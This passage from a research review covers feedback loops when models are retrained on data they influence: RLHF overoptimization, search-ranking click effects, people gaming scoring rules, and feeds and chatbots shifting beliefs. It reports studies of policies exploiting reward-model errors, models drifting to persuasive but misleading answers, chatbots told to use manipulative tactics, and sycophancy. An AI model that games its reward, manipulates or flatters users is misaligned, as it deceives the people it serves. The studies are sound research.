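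Mandal and colleagues also show that the penalty lowers the stable policy's total reward by at most λ/(2(1 − κ)²) compared with the best policy for the same environment. This limit is 3.8 million with λ = 76,000, and 50 even with λ = 1. Neither guarantees anything when the total can't exceed 10.

### How loose the bound is

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid world. A principal steers an actor toward a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, while some cells on the way carry penalties of up to 0.5. Follower agents can override each move, with a penalty of 0.05 per override. Each follower sees a slightly different map, so some of their overrides are unnecessary or harmful. The principal retrains its policy, and the followers respond to each new version.

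A sharpness parameter controls how strongly the followers favor the better option. If two options differ in value by 0.01, the followers choose the better one 51% of the time at a sharpness of 5 and 88% of the time at a sharpness of 200. With λ = 1 and κ = 0.9, retraining converged at a sharpness of 5 but not at 200. At a sharpness of 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and larger values of λ made it converge faster.

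The experiments support the theorem's qualitative claim that smoother responses and stronger penalties help retraining converge, but they also suggest that the numerical bound is far too strict. On a grid of ten or more cells, the theorem would cover λ = 1 only if ε_r were below 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and followers who noticeably adjust to the principal's route would be unlikely to stay below that. The experiments varied sharpness rather than ε_r itself, so they don't show how much too strict the bound is.

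For fixed transitions, a direct calculation shows when retraining converges. The set of achievable occupancy measures is the same in every round, and the penalized optimum is the point in that set closest to r/λ. When r/λ moves, the closest point moves no farther than r/λ does. Changing the deployed policy by one unit therefore changes the next policy by at most ε_r/λ, so retraining converges whenever λ > ε_r. This is the classical condition, with λ as the curvature and ρ = ε_r/λ. The music example shows that the cutoff can't be lowered in general. For 10 states and a sensitivity of 0.01, the 2023 theorem requires a penalty more than seven million times as large as necessary.

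The calculation doesn't apply when the transitions change, because the set of achievable occupancy measures then changes from round to round. The 2023 proof handles this by combining several worst-case bounds, and the resulting condition is strict even when the transitions are fixed.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) gives a much better bound. Mandal and Radanović assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features, so the guarantee depends on the number of features rather than the number of states, which can be very large. For a plain table of states, they report that the required λ falls by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − κ)³, or about 32,000 in the example. With fixed transitions and a separate feature for each state-action pair, their formula gives an even larger improvement.

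| Condition | λ must exceed | Limit on lost reward, out of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 theorem | 76,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2024 theorem | 0.031 | 1.6 |
| Direct calculation | 0.01 | 0.5 |

*All rows assume 10 states, κ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions.*

When transitions do change, the 2024 theorem also limits how sensitive they can be, and a larger λ cannot relax this limit. With two actions per state and κ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.002. If a population's movement between states responds more strongly than this, the theorem does not guarantee convergence, although retraining might still converge.

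These theorems also assume that the operator knows the new rewards and transitions exactly. A real service learns only from the songs it plays, so if its policy never plays jazz, it can't learn how listeners would now react to jazz. The versions of both theorems for sampled data therefore require the deployed policy to overlap enough with the policy that would be best in the new environment.

### Human feedback as a retraining loop

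Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model that scores each answer to predict which one people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores.

Training the policy changes its answers, so the reward model must score text unlike the text it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a reward model fitted to the old policy's answers becomes inaccurate on the new policy's. The policy can then exploit the errors to earn high scores for answers that people wouldn't prefer, which is called overoptimization. In iterated training, the developer collects judgments of the new answers, refits the reward model, and trains the policy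 again.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes iterated RLHF as performative prediction. The deployed model θ is the reward model, and D(θ) is the distribution of prompts and answers after the developer optimizes the policy against θ. Refitting a stable reward model to answers optimized against it leaves it unchanged.

Wolf and colleagues argue that the classical guarantee's condition of finite sensitivity generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. The guarantee also requires a strongly convex loss, which the usual loss is not. It depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged.

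Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when actions tie for the highest reward, a small change in reward can make the optimal policy jump. If two answers both score 1, a policy that always gives the first is optimal. If the second answer's score then rises even slightly, the only optimal policy is to always give the second. This can happen even if people don't react to the model at all, because the jump occurs in the step between the reward model and the answers.

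Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, removes the jump. If the bonus has weight τ and the scores change by at most Δ, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most Δ/(2τ(1 − κ)). The sensitivity is finite for any positive τ, but the bound grows as τ shrinks. For a single choice, κ is 0, so a change of 0.01 in the scores can shift the probabilities by at most 5 percentage points when τ = 0.1. When τ = 0.001, the bound is 500 points, which is no limit because a probability can't change by more than 100.

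Developers more often penalize the policy for moving away from its starting model. The same bound applies with this penalty when the policy chooses among complete answers. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.0001, so the bound allows the answers to change completely when scores change by 0.0002. The real response may be smoother, because training takes a limited number of steps and needn't reach the exact optimum. Wolf and colleagues' argument that the sensitivity condition fails is theoretical, and they don't estimate ε.

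### What four rounds showed

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of the loop with a 410-million-parameter policy and, in most runs, 70-million-parameter reward models. A fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges and labeled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The researchers could therefore compare the score the policy was trained to maximize with the fixed model's score.

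The gap between the two scores narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model ended with negative scores from the judge. By the fourth round, policies that had moved equally far kept positive scores if each round had restarted from the original model. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still overoptimized slightly.

The best results came from training each reward model on the judgments from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. The policy trained this way overoptimized again in the second round, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

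The shrinking improvements are consistent with convergence, but four rounds are too few to establish it. Pooling the data also makes the reward model change more slowly, since only a quarter of the judgments are new by the fourth round. Using only the latest judgments and restarting the policy is closer to retraining as the theory defines it. This version also improved clearly on the first round, though less than pooling did. The comparison uses judges' scores, which could stay level while the reward model kept changing.

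### Changing answers and changing judges

The judge in this experiment rated any given answer the same way in every round, and only the answers it rated changed. The distribution map can therefore be extremely sensitive without changing the correct reward model. With unlimited data, a reward model that could match the judge perfectly would learn the same scores in each round, as long as every answer kept some chance of appearing. Retraining would then settle after one round even if ε were infinite, much as in the video example, where changes in how often a video appeared did not affect its predicted watch time. With a fixed judge, the obstacles to convergence are limited data and a reward model that can't match the judge everywhere.

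Human raters might change too. After reading hundreds of long, flattering answers, they might tire of them or come to expect them. If they tire, the loop could behave like the music service, with each round favoring the style that the previous one neglected. More data and a larger reward model would not stop this, because the raters' preferences would be changing. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues contains no evidence on whether raters change in these ways.

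Evidence that training exploits raters' biases doesn't show that the model changes how raters judge. Xu discusses language models that shifted from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones, which took advantage of biases in human feedback. Constant biases would be enough to produce that shift. Developers could test whether raters' judgments change by having the same raters judge a fixed set of old answers in every round, alongside a comparison group that had not seen the new answers. If verdicts on the old answers shifted only among raters who had seen the new ones, the new answers would have changed how those raters judge.

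## How clicks and strategic behaviour respond to a changed model

Online systems retrain largely on clicks, which change within seconds of a new model being deployed. Much of this change is unplanned, because people click on what the model shows them, but some comes from deliberate attempts to influence what the model does next. People have more reason to try this when a model determines who gets money or credit.

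### Moving a search result by one place

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how attention responds to a changed ranking without help from the search engines. Over five months, 85 volunteers did their everyday searches with a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before the page appeared. For each new search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and people in a trial run gave no sign of noticing them. The researchers analyzed 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

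In Google's own order, the top result received 43% of clicks. One place lower, the same result received 24%.

| Change to the page | Result affected | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top result moves to second place | Top result | 44% |
| Top result moves to third place | Top result | about 63% |
| Second result moves to third place | Second result | 39% |
| Shopping box appears* | Top result | 23% |
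| Shopping box and advertisements appear* | Top result | 44% |
| Both appear, and top result moves to second place* | Top result | 66% |

*\*Only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total.*

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample may not represent search users in general. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result moved two places. The effect is smaller in some other settings, such as search advertising. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an analysis in which the top ad slot drew 21% more clicks than the next one, whereas moving an ordinary result from second to first in the browser experiment raised its clicks by 79%.

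A very small change to a model can move a search result by one place. Suppose a search engine sorts results by a score, and the top two scores for some query are 0.501 and 0.500. Changing one score by 0.002 can swap them, and the click rate of the result that was on top then falls by 19 percentage points. The change in click rate per unit of score is at least 0.19/0.002 = 95. This ratio grows without limit as the two scores get closer, so no finite ε can bound it for a single query.

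Over many queries the jumps average out, as individual thresholds do. If the gaps between the top two scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, lowering every top score by 0.01 swaps 5% of the pairs. The average click rate of the lowered results then falls by about 0.0095, or 0.95 per unit of score. If the gaps are spread between 0 and 0.1, the fall per unit of score doubles to 1.9. The response to a new ranking model therefore depends on how close the scores are as well as on how people read a page. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that position mattered more for queries with more candidate results, and they suspect that those results are closer in relevance.

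### Several stable rankings

The first result received the most clicks on average in every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried. They conclude that all of these rankings are close to performatively stable. An engine that ranked results by raw clicks would tend to keep whichever order it started with.

The condition ρ < 1 allows only one stable model, so if several orders are stable, ρ must be at least 1 for an engine that retrains in this way. Retraining would still settle, but the starting point would determine which order it settled on. An engine could reduce this dependence by comparing clicks on results shown in the same position. Google's top result received more clicks in first place than other results placed there, so the clicks contained information about relevance.

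If a system has several stable states, a temporary disturbance can have a lasting effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo attributes this to the campaign revealing demand for the promoted content that ordinary use had not, which the recommender then learned to meet. A few weeks of data can't show whether the platform had moved to a new stable state or was slowly returning to the old one.

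The browser experiment has a related limit, because it changed the order of results separately for each search and measured only immediate clicks. People who met a worse ranking every day might learn to scroll further or switch to another search engine. The European Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

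### Clicking to teach the algorithm

People also change their clicks when they think an algorithm is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between groups could not come from different recommendations. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to listening time, and a control group read neither.

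The group that read about likes and dislikes gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 in the group that read about listening time and about nine in the control group. The researchers also promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped more songs within five seconds.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not simply trying to please the experimenters, because people used likes less after reading a message about listening time that did not mention likes. If people changed their behavior to get better recommendations, the messages should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no significant difference. They suggest that people brought habits from services such as Spotify, where they already assume that likes matter. In a survey, nearly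 half of the participants said they try to influence their recommendations elsewhere. Some ignore songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many similar ones.

These results are hard to square with a distribution map that assigns one data distribution to each model, because the data changed considerably when only the description of the algorithm changed. The songs came from the same random procedure throughout. An operator who changes how much a like counts without telling users may see little response until they find out. The experiment also can't be used to estimate ε, since there is no obvious distance between an algorithm that uses likes and one that uses listening time.

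Users may also act together. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) point to large grassroots movements on some platforms, in which users encourage others to interact with content strategically. A campaign to get thousands of people to click on the same day could produce a sudden change even if they would otherwise have responded at different times.

### What fully informed people would do

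Research on strategic response usually starts by assuming that a person knows the decision rule exactly, gains a fixed amount from being accepted, and loses more the further they move a recorded feature. The person chooses the change with the greatest net gain.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that under this standard model, the data either stay unchanged or develop a discontinuity. People the rule already accepts have no reason to move. Those it rejects gain nothing by stopping short of the boundary and waste effort by going beyond it, so everyone who moves stops exactly at the boundary. This explains the spike and the gap below it mentioned earlier.

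The gap remains even when moving is harder for some people than for others. This affects who moves, but those who do still move to the boundary. If people can make slightly wasteful choices, the spike spreads out, but the gap remains because nobody deliberately stops short of the boundary.

The discontinuity is in the data under a single rule, and ε can still be small if the spike moves with the cutoff, as an earlier section showed. But the spike can cause problems for an operator who minimizes the number of wrong decisions, because that loss lacks the smoothness and curvature the convergence theorem requires.

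Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants who are more likely than not to repay. If no one games the score, the chance of repayment rises with the credit score and passes 50% at 600. Most applicants will raise their scores by up to 40 points if that gets them accepted, though the higher score does not make them more likely to repay. The others never change their scores.

- If the cutoff is 600 or lower, everyone who moved up to it came from below 600. Fewer than half of them will repay, so the lender does better by raising the cutoff just above them.
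- If the cutoff is above 600, some applicants who never change their scores remain between 600 and the cutoff. More than half of them will repay, so the lender does better by lowering the cutoff.

No cutoff is stable. If every applicant were strategic, nobody would score just below the cutoff, so the lender would gain nothing by lowering it slightly. With scores evenly spread and the chance of repayment rising steadily with score, every cutoff from 620 to 640 would then be stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that no stable rule exists if any positive share of people is not strategic.

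### How errors restore a stable rule

In the noisy-response model, the random errors described earlier make applicants who aim for the lender's cutoff land on both sides of it. The repayment rate near the cutoff therefore changes gradually as the lender moves it, so there can be a cutoff at which borderline applicants repay exactly half the time. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a smooth aggregate response is enough to guarantee that stable rules exist, even when some people are not strategic. Retraining may still fail to reach these rules, because the response can be smooth but very strong when the errors are small.

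Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a spike in American credit scores could have other explanations. Lenders used different cutoffs, considered other information, and charged graduated interest rates. Even fully informed borrowers might have produced a smooth distribution under those conditions. The credit scores show that the simple model doesn't describe American lending well, but they don't establish that borrowers misjudged the rules.

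### Paying people to change how they use their phones

The most detailed measurements of strategic response come from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which reports a field experiment in Kenya with 1,557 smartphone owners. The researchers built an app that imitated digital lenders, which use records of calls, texts and other phone activity to decide who gets a loan. The app recorded how people used their phones and paid them through weekly challenges, but it did not lend money.

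Some challenges rewarded a single behavior, such as paying 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent that week. The researchers drew the amounts at random, and some participants lost money for each action instead. In weeks without incentives, the researchers recorded each person's usual behavior. Later challenges offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having, for example, a high income. The researchers showed some participants the formula used for this classification and hid it from others.

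To turn the responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing a behavior rises with the square of the change. If someone usually sends x₀ texts a week and the rule pays w cents per text, the benefit of sending x texts is

wx − (c/2)(x − x₀)².

Each further text adds w to the reward and c(x − x₀) to the cost. The person stops when these are equal, which gives

x = x₀ + w/c.

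The response is therefore linear in the rule's weight w, with slope 1/c, so people change little when the cost c is high. With several behaviors, c becomes a table of costs, but the response remains linear in the weights.

The researchers revised the paper as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and again as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). The 2026 appendix gives these cost estimates, from which the response follows:

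| Behavior | Cost c (cents per squared action) | Extra actions a week per cent of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calling someone | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Text received on the busiest day | 3.47 | 0.3 |

A simpler calculation in the 2020 version doesn't assume quadratic costs and gives a similar response of 24.5 extra texts for each cent. For many other behaviors, such as using particular apps, the estimated costs are so high that the response is practically zero. An operator can therefore change ε a great deal by choosing which behaviors the model uses.

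The cost of sending a text determines the sensitivity, ε. Raising the weight by one cent raises the average number of texts by about 29 a week. Everyone moves in the same direction, so the Wasserstein distance equals the change in the average, and ε is about 29 texts a week for each cent. If the weight is measured in dollars, ε is about 2,900.

People's answers to hypothetical questions about rewards implied a cost of 3.8 for sending a text, more than a hundred times the cost in the experiment. That would put ε at about 0.26 instead of 29. By contrast, the 177 respondents to a survey, who included researchers and online workers, overall expected behaviors to be easier to change than they were.

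The linear response depends on assuming quadratic costs. If each extra text cost the same amount, people would send none when the reward was below that amount and as many as the payment cap allowed when it was above. If the cost rose with the cube of the change, the response would be proportional to the square root of the weight. That curve is infinitely steep at zero, so no finite ε would bound the response to a rule that began to reward the behavior.

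### A smooth response that keeps retraining from settling

A sensitivity of 29 need not disrupt retraining. If everyone sends the same number of extra texts, the operator's next model subtracts that number and keeps the same weight. Retraining then settles within two rounds, however easy texts are to send.

The problem arises when some people game the rule more than others. Suppose a behavior varies naturally between people with variance 1, and the correct weight on it is 1. People differ in how easily they can game it, for reasons unrelated to their natural behavior. Under a deployed weight w, these differences add variance kw². The added variation carries no information about the outcome, so the best next weight is

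wₜ₊₁ = 1/(1 + kwₜ²).

With k = 1, retraining from a weight of 1 gives weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually converges to 0.68. If the behavior is four times easier to change, responses become four times as large and their variance 16 times as large, so k is 16. The weights are then 0.06, 0.95, 0.07 and 0.94, and retraining eventually alternates between about 0.07 and 0.93. A high weight attracts so much gaming that the next model gives the behavior almost no weight. People then stop gaming it, and the following model gives it a high weight again.

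Near the stable weight, the feedback slope is −2V/(1 + V), where V is the variance from gaming divided by the natural variance. The slope's size is below 1 exactly when V is below 1, so in this example retraining from a nearby weight converges if gaming produces less variance than already existed. Each person's response is linear, so when retraining fails to converge, the cause is the strength of the response, not a jump in it.

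Björkegren and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three behaviors, in which some people could game the rule ten times as easily as others. Retraining on only the latest round made the weight on the most easily changed behavior alternate between high and low. Retraining on all past rounds improved the rule but took more than a thousand rounds to get close to a stable one. In the Kenyan data, people at the 90th percentile could game the rule 2.5 times as easily as people at the 10th.

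### What happened when participants saw the formula

Under the standard rule for guessing income, participants earned 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and lost 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The 2020 cost estimates imply that a participant who saw this formula should have made about 1 more call a week and sent 11 fewer texts. These participants made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, with standard errors of 9 and 15. Those who didn't see the formula made 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. None of these changes is clearly different from zero.

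Jagadeesan and colleagues cite this result as evidence that people respond with errors. The support is weak because phone use varies a lot from week to week and each of these groups' averages was based on fewer than 100 weekly observations. The payment also rose gradually with each call, within upper and lower limits, so the experiment did not test how people approach a cutoff.

When the results for income, intelligence and phone activity are combined, the typical prediction error under the standard rules was $4.00 when the formula was hidden and $4.93 when participants could see it, an increase of 23%. Björkegren and colleagues also tested rules that put less weight on behaviors they had estimated to be easy to change. With these formulas visible, the error was $4.31, which is 8% above the error of the hidden standard rules. Anticipating the response avoided about two thirds of the increase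 in error, without repeated retraining.

These percentages come from the 2020 version, and the estimated strength of gaming has changed since then. The 2020 cost model predicted that revealing the standard income rule would raise the rule's error by 31%. In the 2026 appendix, which uses a slightly different rule and sample, the predicted increase is 8.5% for income and less than 1% for intelligence.

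### Known cutoffs and people who ignore them

Under a cutoff, changing a score brings no benefit unless it reaches the cutoff, so knowing the rule precisely helps more than it does under the Kenyan rules. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) studied a poverty score that determined eligibility for welfare programs in Colombia. After local officials learned the formula, scores bunched on the eligible side of the cutoff. Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

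The officials' new knowledge changed the data without any change in the rule, as the messages did in the music experiment. Applicants acting alone might each misjudge the cutoff differently, and those errors would smooth the response. One official who knows the formula can avoid the errors and place many scores exactly where they qualify.

Researchers can use tax rules to count the people who don't respond. Suppose earning more than 100 raises the tax on a person's whole income from 5% to 10%. Someone who earns 100 keeps 95, while someone who earns 104 keeps only 93.6. Anyone who earns between 100 and about 105.6 would keep more by earning 100. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied jumps of this kind in Pakistan's income tax. They found that taxpayers bunched just below the jumps, but many others stayed in the range where they would have kept more by earning less.

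People who ignore a rule make the aggregate response weaker but not smoother. If 60% of a population never responds and the other 40% respond with a jump, the aggregate response still jumps, but only 40% as far as it would if everyone responded. In the lending example, no cutoff was stable once some applicants were unresponsive. Independent errors do smooth the response, because they spread it over a range of cutoffs.

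The evidence suggests that gaming responds smoothly to a changed model when rewards rise gradually and each further change in behaviour is harder than the last. The response can also be smooth at a cutoff if people have different beliefs about where it is. An abrupt response is most likely when many people can easily reach a cutoff and they, or someone acting for them, know exactly where it is.

Keeping a rule secret can keep the response weak for a while, but people may learn the rule from how an institution applies it. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study in Chile by Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mobarak (2019), in which stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn to evade it. An operator who measured the response before people learned the rule could greatly underestimate ε.

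## How far feeds and chatbots move beliefs

Feeds and chatbots can change what people think as well as what they do, whereas applicants who game a scoring rule change only their behavior. Beliefs reach the training data only through behavior, but a changed belief can affect everything a person clicks, writes or asks in later rounds of retraining.

Beliefs therefore add two steps to the chain from model to data, because the model changes beliefs and the new beliefs change behavior. Nearly all experiments measure the first step. Many report it in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people's answers vary. A shift of 0.1 s.d. is small, since it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

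### Turning a feed down

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics alter what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook lowered the rank of all content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months. These sources supplied 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

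The researchers surveyed both groups after the election, while the treatment was still running. They found no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were 0.03 s.d. or less, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on all eight.

Dividing 0.12 by 0.77 gives at most about 0.16 s.d. of attitude for each s.d. of exposure. In a linear loop, the feedback slope is this rate multiplied by how much like-minded exposure the retrained feed adds for each s.d. that attitudes become more partisan. For the slope to reach 1, the feed would have to go from no like-minded posts to only like-minded posts while attitudes changed by only about 0.7 s.d. Few feeds are likely to respond that strongly. If the same rate held everywhere, feedback through these attitudes would rarely keep a feed from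 converging.

The behavior that Facebook records changed more clearly. Treated users clicked on and liked fewer posts from like-minded sources (down 0.24 s.d.) because they saw fewer, but they were more likely to comment on or reshare those they saw (up 0.13 s.d.). Retraining on those rates would tend to move some of these posts back up the feed, whether or not attitudes changed.

A companion experiment led by Andrew Guess, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced the ranking algorithms with chronological feeds for three months. Users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the change again had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

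A more targeted change did have an effect. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move only the posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. Seeing fewer of these posts made users about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The similar size of the two effects fits a smooth distribution map.

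### Turning a feed on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that people responded asymmetrically to having the algorithm switched on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed and paid them to keep that feed for about seven weeks. Three quarters had been on the algorithmic feed and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

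Switching the feed algorithm on moved attitudes to policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed them by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party identification or hostility between parties.

A distribution map doesn't allow this asymmetry. It depends only on the current model, so the two switches would move attitudes equally far in opposite directions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. The same chronological ranking then shows different posts to people with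 different histories. If this explanation is right, researchers can learn little about an algorithm's initial effect on people by switching it off.

The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the two groups, since they had chosen different feeds beforehand. It remained after the researchers weighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, but unrecorded traits could still matter. The researchers also inferred persistence from the asymmetry and did not survey people months after they had stopped using the algorithmic feed.

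Facebook users may also respond differently to increases and decreases in like-minded content. Nyhan and colleagues tested only a decrease because they thought an increase would be unethical, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect.

The experiment on X compared only two settings, so it can't show whether the response is gradual. If a single post is enough to make someone follow an activist, a feed with a tenth as many algorithmic posts might still have most of the effect.

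The slope also depends on how we measure the change in the feed. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by about 3 percentage points, while the Facebook experiment cut the share of like-minded posts by 17.5 points. X's users therefore look far more sensitive per point of change. But X's algorithm also cut posts from news organizations by 58% and raised those from political activists by 27%, and either change might account for the effect.

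Short exposure to slanted recommendations seems to do little. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In three of them, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each from four recommendations. The balanced system recommended two videos from each side, while the slanted system recommended three from the same side as the video just watched. Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average.

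The slanted version raised the share of videos that matched the viewer's politics by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. If viewers had chosen at random, it would have risen by about 12. Attitudes hardly moved, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slant significantly shifted policy attitudes in only two comparisons, by 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment. What people watched, which is the data a real site would retrain on, therefore changed much more than what they believed. Liu and colleagues caution that the effects might be larger over months of viewing or in a small, vulnerable group.

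### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

A conversation can move opinions much further, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition they raised agreement with that position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would raise it by 15.9 points.

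This study comes closest to measuring a response curve, because it varied the models in steps. Across 17 models that differed more than a thousandfold in training computation, each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). Doubling the computation would add about 0.5 points, so the response looks gradual on this measure.

However, two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, despite having the same estimated computation. That is more than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The versions differed in post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves in conversation. Developers who retrain a chatbot on user feedback also change this stage, so the computation curve may be a poor guide to how much opinions would move between rounds of retraining.

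The number of factual claims in a conversation may be a better measure of the distance between two chatbots. Prompts that led to more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate.

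One month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points. An operator who retrained within days of a single conversation would therefore measure much greater sensitivity than one who waited a month.

Some changes in belief last longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

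These experiments measure how much beliefs change when a chatbot tries to persuade people, compared with no persuasion on the issue. In repeated retraining, each chatbot replaces another that may be almost as persuasive, so beliefs would usually change much less from one round to the next.

A large change in how a chatbot argues need not change its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another the same goal without those instructions. A control group read slanted information cards.

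In the policy conversations, 30% of the first version's replies contained manipulative tactics, compared with 9% of the second's. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the health conversations, only the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. So the response curve may be nearly flat for one topic and steeper for another. It also varies between populations. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

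The study can't provide a value for ε because it counts how many people moved without measuring how far. A move from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counts as a reversal, just as a move from 10 to 90 does.

Chatbots can also influence the data without changing anyone's mind. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested arguments in favor, and others had one that suggested arguments against. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterward. But a model trained on such posts would learn from the earlier model's suggestions even if the writers' opinions had stayed the same.

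### Chatbots that agree with their users

Most chatbots aren't instructed to persuade, but they often agree with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other endorsed them less often. Straight after the conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had used the other version (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75).

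This effect is large, but it is a difference between two chatbots, and the less agreeable one may have produced part of it by making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues (2025), found in three experiments that sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect.

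In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. One group used no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 s.d. closer together with the chatbot than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 s.d. in tasks with a correct answer.

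They then made the chatbot more sycophantic, which widened the gap from 29 to 59 points. Choices moved apart again, to about where they had been without a chatbot. If they had compared only the very sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, they would have seen little effect on how polarized choices are, because two opposing effects canceled out.
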